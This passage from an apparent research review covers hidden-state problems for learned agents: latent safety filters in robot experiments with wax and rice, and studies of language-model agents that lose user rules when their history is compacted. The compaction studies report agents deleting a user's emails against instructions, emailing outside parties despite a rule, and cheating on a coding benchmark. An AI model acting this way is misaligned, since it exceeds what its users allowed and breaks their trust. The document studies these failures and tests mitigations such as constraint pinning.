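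Part of the apparent gain in safety comes from these interruptions, since a run that ends in a stuck state cannot fail later. This is acceptable if the aircraft can stop and call for help, but stopping may not be safe on an active runway, and the model does not include what happens after an interruption.

### When conditions change

Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new controller or shield can invalidate the coverage of a prediction set, but a table with separate error rates for each state remains valid. A change in the light can alter the error rates within a state, which makes the table wrong too. Confidence intervals around the rates help only if the new rates stay inside them.

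The table's validity under a new controller also depends on how finely the designer divides the states. TaxiNet's central strip is 3.2 metres wide, and the network may make different errors near the strip's edge than in its middle. A controller that keeps the aircraft near the edge could change the error rate for the whole strip.

Recent work tries to model the conditions explicitly. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a network to generate camera images from the system's state and physical quantities such as the lighting. A verification algorithm can then check every combination of these within stated ranges, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers. Their generated images were closer to held-out images than those of earlier generators, both for aircraft taxiing and for a car's emergency braking.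 They ran the verification only on braking. In the version with colour images, it determined for over 80% of the possible states whether the system was safe. They point out that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful.

Engineers still have to choose which conditions to include. Tables for bright and dark images would not reveal the danger at the runway intersection if all the images came from ordinary stretches of runway. Simulated runs can help engineers find such conditions, and they can then measure the network's errors there. A computed failure probability still depends on those measurements, and it applies only while the aircraft operates in the conditions that engineers measured.

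## Robot experiments with learned internal states

TaxiNet's designers chose a distance and an angle as its agent state, so engineers can compare each estimate with the true value. The relevant quantities are much harder to list for a robot that pours, cooks or handles soft bags. Such robots often learn an internal state from camera images, and training determines what the state contains. In several experiments, the learned state lacked the one quantity that separated safe actions from dangerous ones, and the safety filter that relied on that state failed or became far too cautious.

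### Latent world models and safety filters

A latent world model is a world model whose internal state is a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from observations. For safe control, it needs three parts:

- An encoder turns the observation o into an internal state z, often using the previous internal state as well.
- Learned dynamics predict the next internal state z′ from z and an action a.
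- A safety classifier gives each internal state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is unsafe.

Researchers train these parts on recorded runs with every moment labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The labels usually mark visible failures, such as a bag spilling its contents (Agrawal, Seo et al., *AnySafe*, 2025).

A latent safety filter uses the model to check the actions that a separate task policy proposes. It learns a value

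Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′)}

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Q is the lowest score the robot will meet if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. If the scores along that path are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, then Q is −0.2, and the model predicts that the robot can no longer avoid a failure after a. When Q is at or below a chosen threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest Q. The robot learns Q by practising inside the world model, so this stage of training causes no real accidents.

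*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compared a filter of this kind with one that received the true state. The task, a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, is simple enough for a numerical solution to serve as the ground truth. Most tasks that latent filters are meant for have no such solution.

The belief-based methods described earlier use a POMDP with known states, in which the designer can list temperature as a hidden variable. A robot without a thermometer can then assign probabilities to different temperatures and act cautiously when it is unsure. Latent filters instead use a latent world model, which learns the set of possible states from data. If the data never reveal the temperature, the internal state may not represent it, in which case the robot cannot represent its uncertainty about temperature either.

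### Heating wax

Matthew Kim, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy tested this problem on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and has to lift the pan before the wax passes 72 °C. Its task policy leaves the pan on the hotplate, so only the safety filter can prevent overheating.

The arm carries a colour camera and a thermal camera. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm up and down, then trained one world model on the colour images and another on both kinds of image. They tested each resulting filter 20 times. The arm lifted the pan every time with the filter that used both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 trials (85%) with the filter that used only the colour camera.

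Kim and colleagues call the cause an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not show whether the robot is currently breaking the safety limit. Wax that has passed 72 °C has often visibly melted in places, but its colour and shape do not reliably indicate its temperature.

The filter with only the colour camera often intervened before the limit, but its replacement action left the pan on the plate. False predictions of overheating may explain this. Kim and colleagues had both world models predict what would happen over 16 steps of recorded actions. The colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one example, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat while the robot was lifting the pan away from the heat. If the predicted danger is the same for lifting and waiting, the filter cannot identify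 lifting as the safer action.

Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation where they knew the true state. A vehicle starts on a circular hot plate and has to leave before its heat passes a limit. Thermal images show the heat directly, but in colour images an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the plate. The filter that used both kinds of image drove the vehicle off the plate in time. The colour-only filter learned to avoid leaving, because visible damage appeared only after the vehicle left, so it kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated.

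### Pouring rice

In a second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. More than five spilled grains count as a failure. The colour camera clearly shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some information about the contents. Kim and colleagues call this second problem a prediction gap, because the robot can detect a failure but cannot reliably predict it.

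This filter is simpler. The task policy proposes a short sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and the robot stops if the highest predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold. To test the predictions alone, Kim and colleagues switched the filter off and let the robot tilt a full bottle 50 times. The colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch sensing did so for one such sequence.

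Half of the training runs used an empty bottle. A model that cannot tell full bottles from empty ones should therefore predict a spill with a probability of about 0.5 for a tilt that always empties a full bottle. Uncertainty about when the spill would happen would lower this probability, but the predictions were below 0.2 in most cases, which suggests that the model was also poorly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction would only be an average over full and empty bottles, like the junction robot's average over the two signs.

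The model had looked good on recorded data, where it missed only about 6% of unsafe outcomes over 16-step predictions. One likely reason is that many of the sequences began with rice already visible, which makes the prediction easy.

### Measuring the information in an image

A designer would like to find such gaps before a robot fails. For estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

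I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives a score between 0, if the image gives no information about the safety label, and 1, if it fully determines the label. The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute exactly, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its prediction errors to estimate a lower bound on the score.

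| Task and input | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, thermal | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

For wax, accuracy differs by only ten percentage points between the two cameras, because most moments are safe. About 10% of outcomes in the 16-step tests were unsafe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right about 90% of the time while providing no information. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe moments, so that classifier would score 50%. By this measure, colour images were only somewhat better than guessing.

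The information score has two limits. First, a low score can come from a weak classifier rather than an uninformative image. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the thermal image passed a fixed value, so the thermal image fully determines the label and a perfect classifier would score 1. The encoder and linear classifier together scored 0.801. Second, the score covers one image at a time, whereas an agent with memory might infer the temperature from how long the pan has been on the plate.

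Colour images score 0.962 for rice because they show whether rice has already spilled. A designer who relied on this score would conclude the colour camera was sufficient and miss the prediction gap.

### Training with a sensor the robot later lacks

The obvious remedy for the wax robot is to keep the thermal camera. Kim and colleagues also tried using it only during training. The encoder received colour images, but the world model was trained to reproduce both the colour and the thermal image from its internal state. After training, the robot used only the colour camera.

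| Images in training | Images in use | Pan lifted | Temperature when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | 68.7 ± 6.1 °C |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 70.9 ± 1.5 °C |
| Colour, with thermal images to reproduce | Colour | 20 of 20 | 67.4 ± 4.2 °C |

The temperatures are converted from the reported image brightness, on the assumption that brightness rises evenly from 57 to 77 °C.

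Thermal training restored lifting in all 20 trials, but the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera. The information score stayed low, at 0.15, because training cannot add information to a colour image. The training probably taught the model that lifting cools the wax and waiting heats it, which is enough to choose the right action but not to time it correctly. The upper end of the temperature range in the table is 71.6 °C, just below the limit, so the success rate for lifting is a poor measure of how much margin the robot had.

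### Recalibrating the threshold

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold. They used conformal prediction on the 50 recorded spills to set a threshold that should let through at most about 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch sensing.

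They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Filter | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pouring allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The task policy had been trained to spill, but both filters prevented most accidents. Their spill rates were equal because both were calibrated to the same target rate, regardless of their sensors. Better sensors only reduce needless stops. The colour-only filter allowed the motion about equally often with full and empty bottles because it could not tell them apart. It prevented spills by blocking nearly every motion.

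A spill rate of 14% would be far too high for anything more harmful than rice. The calibration method needs at least 99 recorded failures to guarantee a rate of 1%, and more to guarantee a lower rate. Collecting that many failures on a real robot is acceptable with rice but would be too dangerous with boiling oil.

### Information that the encoder discards

The colour camera could not detect the temperature or the contents of the bottle. An encoder can also discard something plainly visible. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze with one extra block in a random place. The block appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed.

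The researchers compared three ways of using safety labels. The first trained a classifier on top of a finished world model, the second added the labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder for safety alone. To test whether each internal state encoded the block's position, they built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They calibrated the three resulting safety filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

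| Use of safety labels | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Added to the model's training | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first filter met its 2% limit on average, yet it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The average hid this because most of the dangers in the maze were walls, which do not move. With the first design, the ball reached 39% of the goals that the block did not cut off. With the separate encoder, it reached 72%, as many as with no filter, but it hit walls in 6% of runs instead of 1%.

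A second encoder helps here because the image shows the block. It could not have helped the wax robot, whose colour images did not show the temperature. Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment and trained the first two designs once each, so the size of the differences may not carry over to other robots.

Checking the world model's predictions may not reveal a missing quantity. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system whose latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes increasingly dangerous. No monitor that reads only the internal state can detect this. They also prove that a safety proof for the internal state can carry over to the physical system if the discarded part of the state settles down by itself. The proof then needs two safety margins, one for model errors and one for differences in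 safety between states that the encoder cannot distinguish.

### Safe learning from images in simulation

Other researchers have trained complete agents from images in simulators, where accidents do no harm and the true state is available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC. Its latent model predicts the safety cost as well as the next image and the reward, which encourages the internal state to keep information about hazards. A second network estimates the future cost of each action, and training applies a penalty that rises when the agent's actual cost exceeds the limit.

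The experiments covered six simulated navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three training runs per task. The agent ended up within the limit on five tasks and slightly over it on the other. Making the penalty adapt three times as fast improved safety on that task but reduced the reward.

In another task, the agent had to push a box that blocked its camera. Without that view, it earned little reward, much less than agents with other sensors, but it stayed safe because an agent that does little in this task causes little harm. Doing little would not have kept the wax robot safe, because leaving the pan alone was dangerous.

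*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses extra information during training, as the wax robot did with thermal images. It trains one world model on camera images and another on data from the simulator, such as the positions of hazards and the agent's speed. Training pulls the first model's internal state towards one that also includes the simulator data. The networks that estimate future reward and cost also receive the simulator data. The finished agent uses only the camera.

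Huang and colleagues compared it with SafeDreamer, a similar method without the extra data, and with an agent that learned to copy a teacher that had them. These are averages over three simulated tasks:

| Method | Reward | Safety cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 hours |
| Copying an informed teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 hours |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 hours |

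PIGDreamer earned 136% more reward with 28% more training time, but its safety cost was slightly higher than SafeDreamer's. The copying agent did worst on both measures, probably because its teacher reacted to things the agent could not see. Extra training data can therefore make an agent less safe if the agent learns actions that depend on information it will not have.

On a separate set of tasks, the cost limit was 2. In one of the paper's comparisons, PIGDreamer's costs on three of these tasks are 4.2, 6.8 and 12.5, but in another they are 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 on the same three, so it is unclear how reliably the agent meets the limit. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that aligns the internal states, most of the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the content of the agent's own state mattered more than better estimates of cost during training.

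The paper also presents a theorem as evidence that agents without the extra information underestimate future harm. The proof compares the highest total that any policy could achieve with knowledge of the state to the highest total without it. When the total is a cost, the most harmful policy has the highest total, so the theorem is little evidence about an agent that tries to avoid harm. For any fixed policy, a correct belief about the state gives the correct expected cost.

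### From laboratory tasks to other robots

Wang and colleagues point out that PIGDreamer's main results are reward and cost, which show how the agent behaves but not whether its internal state represents the hazards. The same is true of Safe SLAC's. An agent could have a low cost because it recognises hazards or because it rarely came near one during the test. The survey adds that PIGDreamer provides no general way to certify that a learned state contains all the information needed for safety. The survey also separates evidence about a model's predictions, its plans, its behaviour and its long-term operation, because success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

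The wax and rice experiments connect the first three of these levels by measuring what the images show, what the model predicts and what the robot does. They are good evidence that missing information can disable a safety filter, because the robot and the task stay the same while the sensors change. The difference between 3 lifts in 20 trials and 20 in 20 is too large to be chance variation between trials. It could still partly reflect luck in training, because Kim and colleagues deployed the best saved version of each filter and did not repeat the comparison over many training runs. A similar failure in the simulated vehicle makes that explanation less likely.

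The trials are much weaker evidence of how often a working robot would fail. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 80% to 100%. The hotplate, the wax and the camera position also stayed much the same throughout, and no one tested the filters over months of use or after a software update.

Kim and colleagues also knew in advance that temperature was the missing quantity, because they had chosen it, and they used a sensor that measured it to label the data. Computing the information score requires these labels, and thermal training also requires thermal images. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gaps are harder to identify in more complex environments. If a kitchen robot's designers had never considered that a pan might overheat, their labels would not mark overheating as unsafe, and the colour camera could get a high information score.

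## Experiments on language-model agents that summarise their history

The wax robot's internal state was a vector of numbers, so researchers needed probes and repeated trials to discover that it did not include the temperature. A language-model agent that summarises its history acts on text that people can read directly. Researchers who examined such summaries in 2026 found that they usually stated the task but often omitted the rules for carrying it out.

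### How context compaction works

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Before each step, the software that runs the agent, known as a scaffold, sends the model its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and this limit is called its context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, study tasks that produce several hundred thousand tokens per run, which is more than many models can read. Most scaffolds handle such tasks with context compaction:

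1. After each turn, the scaffold compares the length of the history with a threshold, typically 90–95% of the context window.
2. Once the history reaches the threshold, the scaffold asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarise what it has done and what remains to be done.
3. The scaffold discards the old history and starts a fresh context with its fixed instructions and the summary. Some scaffolds also keep the last few turns.
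4. The agent works from this shorter context until the next compaction, when the model summarises the old summary together with everything since.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the summary is then the agent's only record of the older history, and that the next summary builds on it. The summary is therefore a recursively updated agent state, and anything it omits is lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere. A coding agent can reread its files, and many scaffolds resend the operator's system message every time, but a rule that a user typed during the session may exist only in the history.

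Summaries are also very short. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average compression of 182 to 1 for histories of 100,000 tokens, which leaves about 550 tokens. Summaries were only slightly longer for longer histories. In one set-up, a 10,000-token history produced a 672-token summary, and a 100,000-token history produced an 857-token summary.

### The belief that a summary supports

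Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe this situation as a POMDP. An agent with its full history h could base its actions on the belief P(s | h). An agent that has only a summary m can do no better than the summary-induced belief:

P(s | m) = Σ_h P(s | h) P(h | m)

The sum runs over all histories that could have produced the same summary, each weighted by its probability given that summary. The agent cannot tell these histories apart, even when they require different actions, which is another case of aliasing. A user's rule is part of the hidden state here because it determines which actions have a safety cost.

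The formula also shows that a missing fact can be informative. Suppose that the junction robot relies on a written summary, which mentions the sign in 90% of runs with sign A but only 50% of runs with sign B. If the signs are equally frequent, 30% of summaries omit the sign, and 0.25/0.30, or 83%, of these come from runs with sign B. A robot that used these frequencies would turn right whenever the summary omitted the sign, and would fall in 5% of runs, compared with 15% if it tossed a coin. Language models may lack information about what their summaries tend to omit, so they can do worse than the formula allows.

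### A rule, a summary and a forbidden request

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how agents behave after a summary replaces a rule they had been following. Each run begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a series of harmless tasks that lengthen the history. The agent then receives a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes all the details the agent needs, so missing information is not a reason to refuse. A program checks whether the agent's action breaks the rule, for example by including an outside address.

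Chen tested nine rules on seven models, with three runs for each combination. This makes 189 runs per condition and 1,323 in all seven conditions, some of which involved an adversary. The table shows how often agents did what the rule forbids:

| Model | Rule never given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
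| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The first column is the baseline for the last. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in only 47% of runs, so a rate of 30% after compaction means that the rule had lost most of its effect. DeepSeek's agent took the forbidden action more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than with no rule (10 of 27). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look routine, but the difference could be chance.

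Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it was still in the summary, and in 38% of the 315 runs where it was not. These figures include the runs with an adversary. When three AI judges rechecked 81 compaction runs by majority vote, the result was nearly the same, with no violations in the 18 runs where the rule survived and violations in 40% of the other 63.

This pattern could arise because some models both write better summaries and behave more cautiously. To rule this out, Chen edited the summaries for GLM-5.1. The agent never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history, which included the rule. When given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. Restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to 0%, so the omission caused the violations in this test.

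### One model summarises and another acts

GLM-5.1 had no violations after ordinary compaction, either because it wrote good summaries or because it was careful without the rule. To separate these explanations, Chen had one model write the summary and another choose the action, using five of the rules and 15 runs per combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
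|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

No agent broke the rule in more than 13% of runs when it used GLM's summaries, but GLM broke it in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. GLM's low violation rate therefore came mainly from its summaries. The acting model also matters, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs when DeepSeek acted but only 33% when Claude did. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent is therefore slightly overstated.

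A safety test of a model in one scaffold may therefore not apply to the same model in another. Chen also ran GLM with the summariser from LangMem, a published memory tool for agents, and GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

Summary length also matters. With a 300-word limit, the rule survived 88% of the time and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, those figures were 23% and 28%. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate may be too high for scaffolds that allow longer summaries. It may be too low for agents that compact their history repeatedly, because the main experiment involved only one compaction. In a separate test with repeated compaction, the violation rate rose to 78% after four rounds.

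### Organisational rules and trained norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as writing emails only in English or buying nothing above $100. The other four rules prohibited actions that models often refuse without being told to, such as revealing a customer's social security number or deleting a production database. Compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 50% for the company policies, but only to 6% for the other four rules.

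Models learn to refuse obviously harmful requests in training, so this behaviour is stored in their weights and compaction doesn't change it. A company policy exists only in text, which compaction can remove. Many safety tests measure such refusals, and an agent could pass all of them after every compaction even if it had forgotten its operator's rules.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule comes from. In tests on three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool.

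### Rules in long coding tasks

Chen's histories were short and artificial. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied much longer runs, including some from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but can't see the source code of. The first message contains three rules: the agent must not copy the program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. An AI judge read each summary and recorded which rules were missing.

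On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summarisation prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Human reviewers checked 110 summaries and found that the judge's errors were usually missing rules counted as present, so the true losses are probably slightly larger.

| Model | Rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
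|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The average rule loss probably rises over a run partly because some models compact more often than others. At the lowest compaction threshold in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 28 times per run on average and Claude Opus 4.6 only five times. Most late summaries therefore come from GPT-5.3-Codex, which also loses the most rules, so the average would rise even if no model got worse.

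Benchmark scores barely reflected this. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with context windows of about a million tokens. The agents could reread their own files to recover their progress but not the rules, which the files did not contain.

Salle and colleagues analysed 44 real coding sessions that included at least one compaction, to see what happens to instructions that people give as they go. They extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and 81% survived in the next summary, or about 75% under a stricter judge. Summaries omitted only 6% of the requests for features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. A coding agent can often infer a requested feature from the code it has already written, but not that it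 should ask before changing a particular file.

### From a lost rule to a broken rule

A rule can disappear without consequences if the agent never has occasion to break it. An agent may also break a rule before any compaction takes place. Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating in ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so that lost rules could not explain its onset. Their more detailed count shows that this holds only for Claude Opus 4.6:

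| Model | Runs with a violation | Before first compaction | Later, rule missing from summary | Later, rule still in summary | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the rules the GPT models broke were missing from their latest summary. But their summaries omitted most rules most of the time, so this would often happen by coincidence. Salle and colleagues therefore compared missing rules with surviving ones between one compaction and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the missing rules and 0.3% of the surviving ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 surviving ones (19%), a difference in the same direction that is also inconclusive.

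An experiment with an email inbox gave a clearer result. After a reported case in which an agent had deleted a user's emails, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions when sent a message such as "continue". The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept it. The sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the follow-up message, so they are not fully independent.

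The 37% is close to Chen's 38%, and both are far above the 0.6% in ProgramBench, probably because agents in ProgramBench had less occasion to break the rule. Chen's final request asks for the forbidden action, and deleting emails is the obvious next step in cleaning an inbox, but an agent rebuilding a program may go through many compactions without needing the internet. The low rate in ProgramBench therefore doesn't mean that losing a rule is harmless, and the high rates in the other two experiments don't predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

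### Why estimates of survival range from 17% to 81%

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long histories, usually once at the beginning, and checked whether each was still in the summary. They report that 17% of constraints survived, compared with 81% in the coding sessions. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap.

The 17% is an average over eight methods of shortening a history, two of which do not write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, so both lost nearly everything. Averaging the published results for the other six methods gives about 9% for the four set-ups with openly available models and 50% for the two with GPT-5.4-mini. Results with GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the prompt and the type of conversation.

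The histories differed too. For the chat scenario, Wang and colleagues joined about 128 conversations into one. They matched the conversations by topic, but suggest that the many turns and lower coherence may help explain why so few constraints survived in this scenario. In real sessions, users often give instructions about the current work and may repeat them. Constraints also survived more often near the end of a history and in shorter histories. In one set-up with histories of 100,000 tokens, 36% of constraints survived from the beginning and 80% from the end. With histories of 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%.

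But artificial histories don't fully explain the losses, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. These tests did not include GPT-5.4-mini, and results can differ greatly between models. In ProgramBench, with the same prompt and rules, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's kept only 9%.

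The two studies also counted different things. The 81% includes feature requests, which Wang and colleagues would count as part of the task. For prohibitions and working instructions alone, the figure is about 64%. The judge in the coding study accepted a constraint if the summary clearly implied it, whereas Wang and colleagues required it to appear as an instruction.

An agent can infer less from the absence of a rule in a summary when summaries often drop rules. Suppose that half of all users forbid the agent to delete files. If 81% of these prohibitions survive summarisation, there is still a 16% chance that the user gave one when the summary contains none. If 17% survive, the chance is 45%. An agent about to do something irreversible should therefore not treat a missing prohibition as permission.

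The exact rates in the compaction studies may already be out of date, because newer models are now in use and Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries. However, even a better summary has to omit something, because it is shorter than the history it summarises.

### Storing rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which is to instruct the model to preserve every constraint the user had given when it writes the summary. In the chat scenario, this raised the share of constraints that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, so most were still lost.

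Keeping the rules out of the summary works better. Chen's method, called constraint pinning, stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the method used about 47 extra tokens. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original history.

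A real scaffold must also recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. This kept between 90% and 95% of constraints in the three scenarios. Rules about actions, which probably matter most for safety, were kept least often, at 88%. Neither method works well for expectations that a user never states as a rule.

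Repeating a rule after compaction does not ensure that the agent follows it. In the inbox experiment, doing so reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, an error that repeating the rule does not correct.

Agents can also break a user's constraint when they keep the full history. In another test, an agent with tools followed the constraint in 73% of cases when it had the whole history of about 100,000 tokens, and in 32% after the history was compacted into a summary. When the constraint came directly after the summary, the agent followed it in 99.7% of cases. In theory the full history contains at least as much information as a summary, but a model can overlook a sentence in a long text, so a short summary with a reliable list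 of rules may be safer.

### Explicit beliefs

A list of rules does not help with facts that the agent is unsure about. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose computing the belief outside the language model. The model receives only the exact probability of each hidden state and chooses the action.

The experiment used a standard problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two readings that agree, the expected reward is about +6.7, so the agent should listen again before it opens a door.

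GPT-4o with the computed belief chose the safe door in 38 of 40 runs. With only the latest observation it did so in 32, because it always opened a door after the first reading. A version that kept a written description of its uncertainty also opened a door after the first reading and succeeded in 32 runs, so the text memory brought no benefit in this test. The gain from computed probabilities is less certain than the first batch suggests, because the set-up with the computed belief succeeded in only 21 of 25 runs in a second batch.

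The three versions showed no clear difference in reward on a larger problem, a simulated attack on a network of six machines. The module also needs a correct POMDP of the task, which nobody has for most office or coding work. If the model receives only this belief, it does not receive rules that a user mentions in conversation unless the designer has provided a separate place for them.

Liu and colleagues train the model to write clearer summaries, so they don't have to specify a POMDP. After each summary, they ask the model what progress it has made and what information it still needs, and measure how uncertain its answer is. Training rewards both success on the task and summaries that lead to less uncertainty. On questions about texts of 896,000 tokens, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 74.2% to 79.7%. The average reward in a simulated web shop rose from 70.9 to 77.3.

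When Liu and colleagues asked directly for the final answer instead, accuracy in one test fell from 80.5% to 78.2%, below the result of training on success alone, because the model learned to be confident too early. A summary that omits a prohibition could cause a similar problem, since it can still describe the task clearly and the model may have no doubts about what to do next. The experiments measured only task success, so they do not show whether this kind of training helps summaries keep more rules.

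### Learned compact states

Other researchers use training to determine what the agent remembers. *PABU* (2026) trains one model both to write a compact text belief and to choose actions from it. Several groups similarly train summarising and acting together, but *SuffiCE* (2026) describes these methods as immature and says they generalise poorly. One difficulty, according to *RECAP* (2026), is that the final reward evaluates the whole run and gives only indirect feedback on each summary.

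*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces the summary with a short computer program. At each step, the program computes the next state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. For a household task, the state might record the agent's location, the cupboards it has searched and the object it is holding. A language model proposes and revises many programs, and a search keeps the shortest states that preserve at least 90% of the agent's original success rate on training tasks.

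The researchers tested the programs on ten types of household and science tasks. The best programs reduced the model's input by 71% on household tasks and 57% on science tasks, though one type of task needed slightly more input than before. Across all ten types, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there was no clear change.

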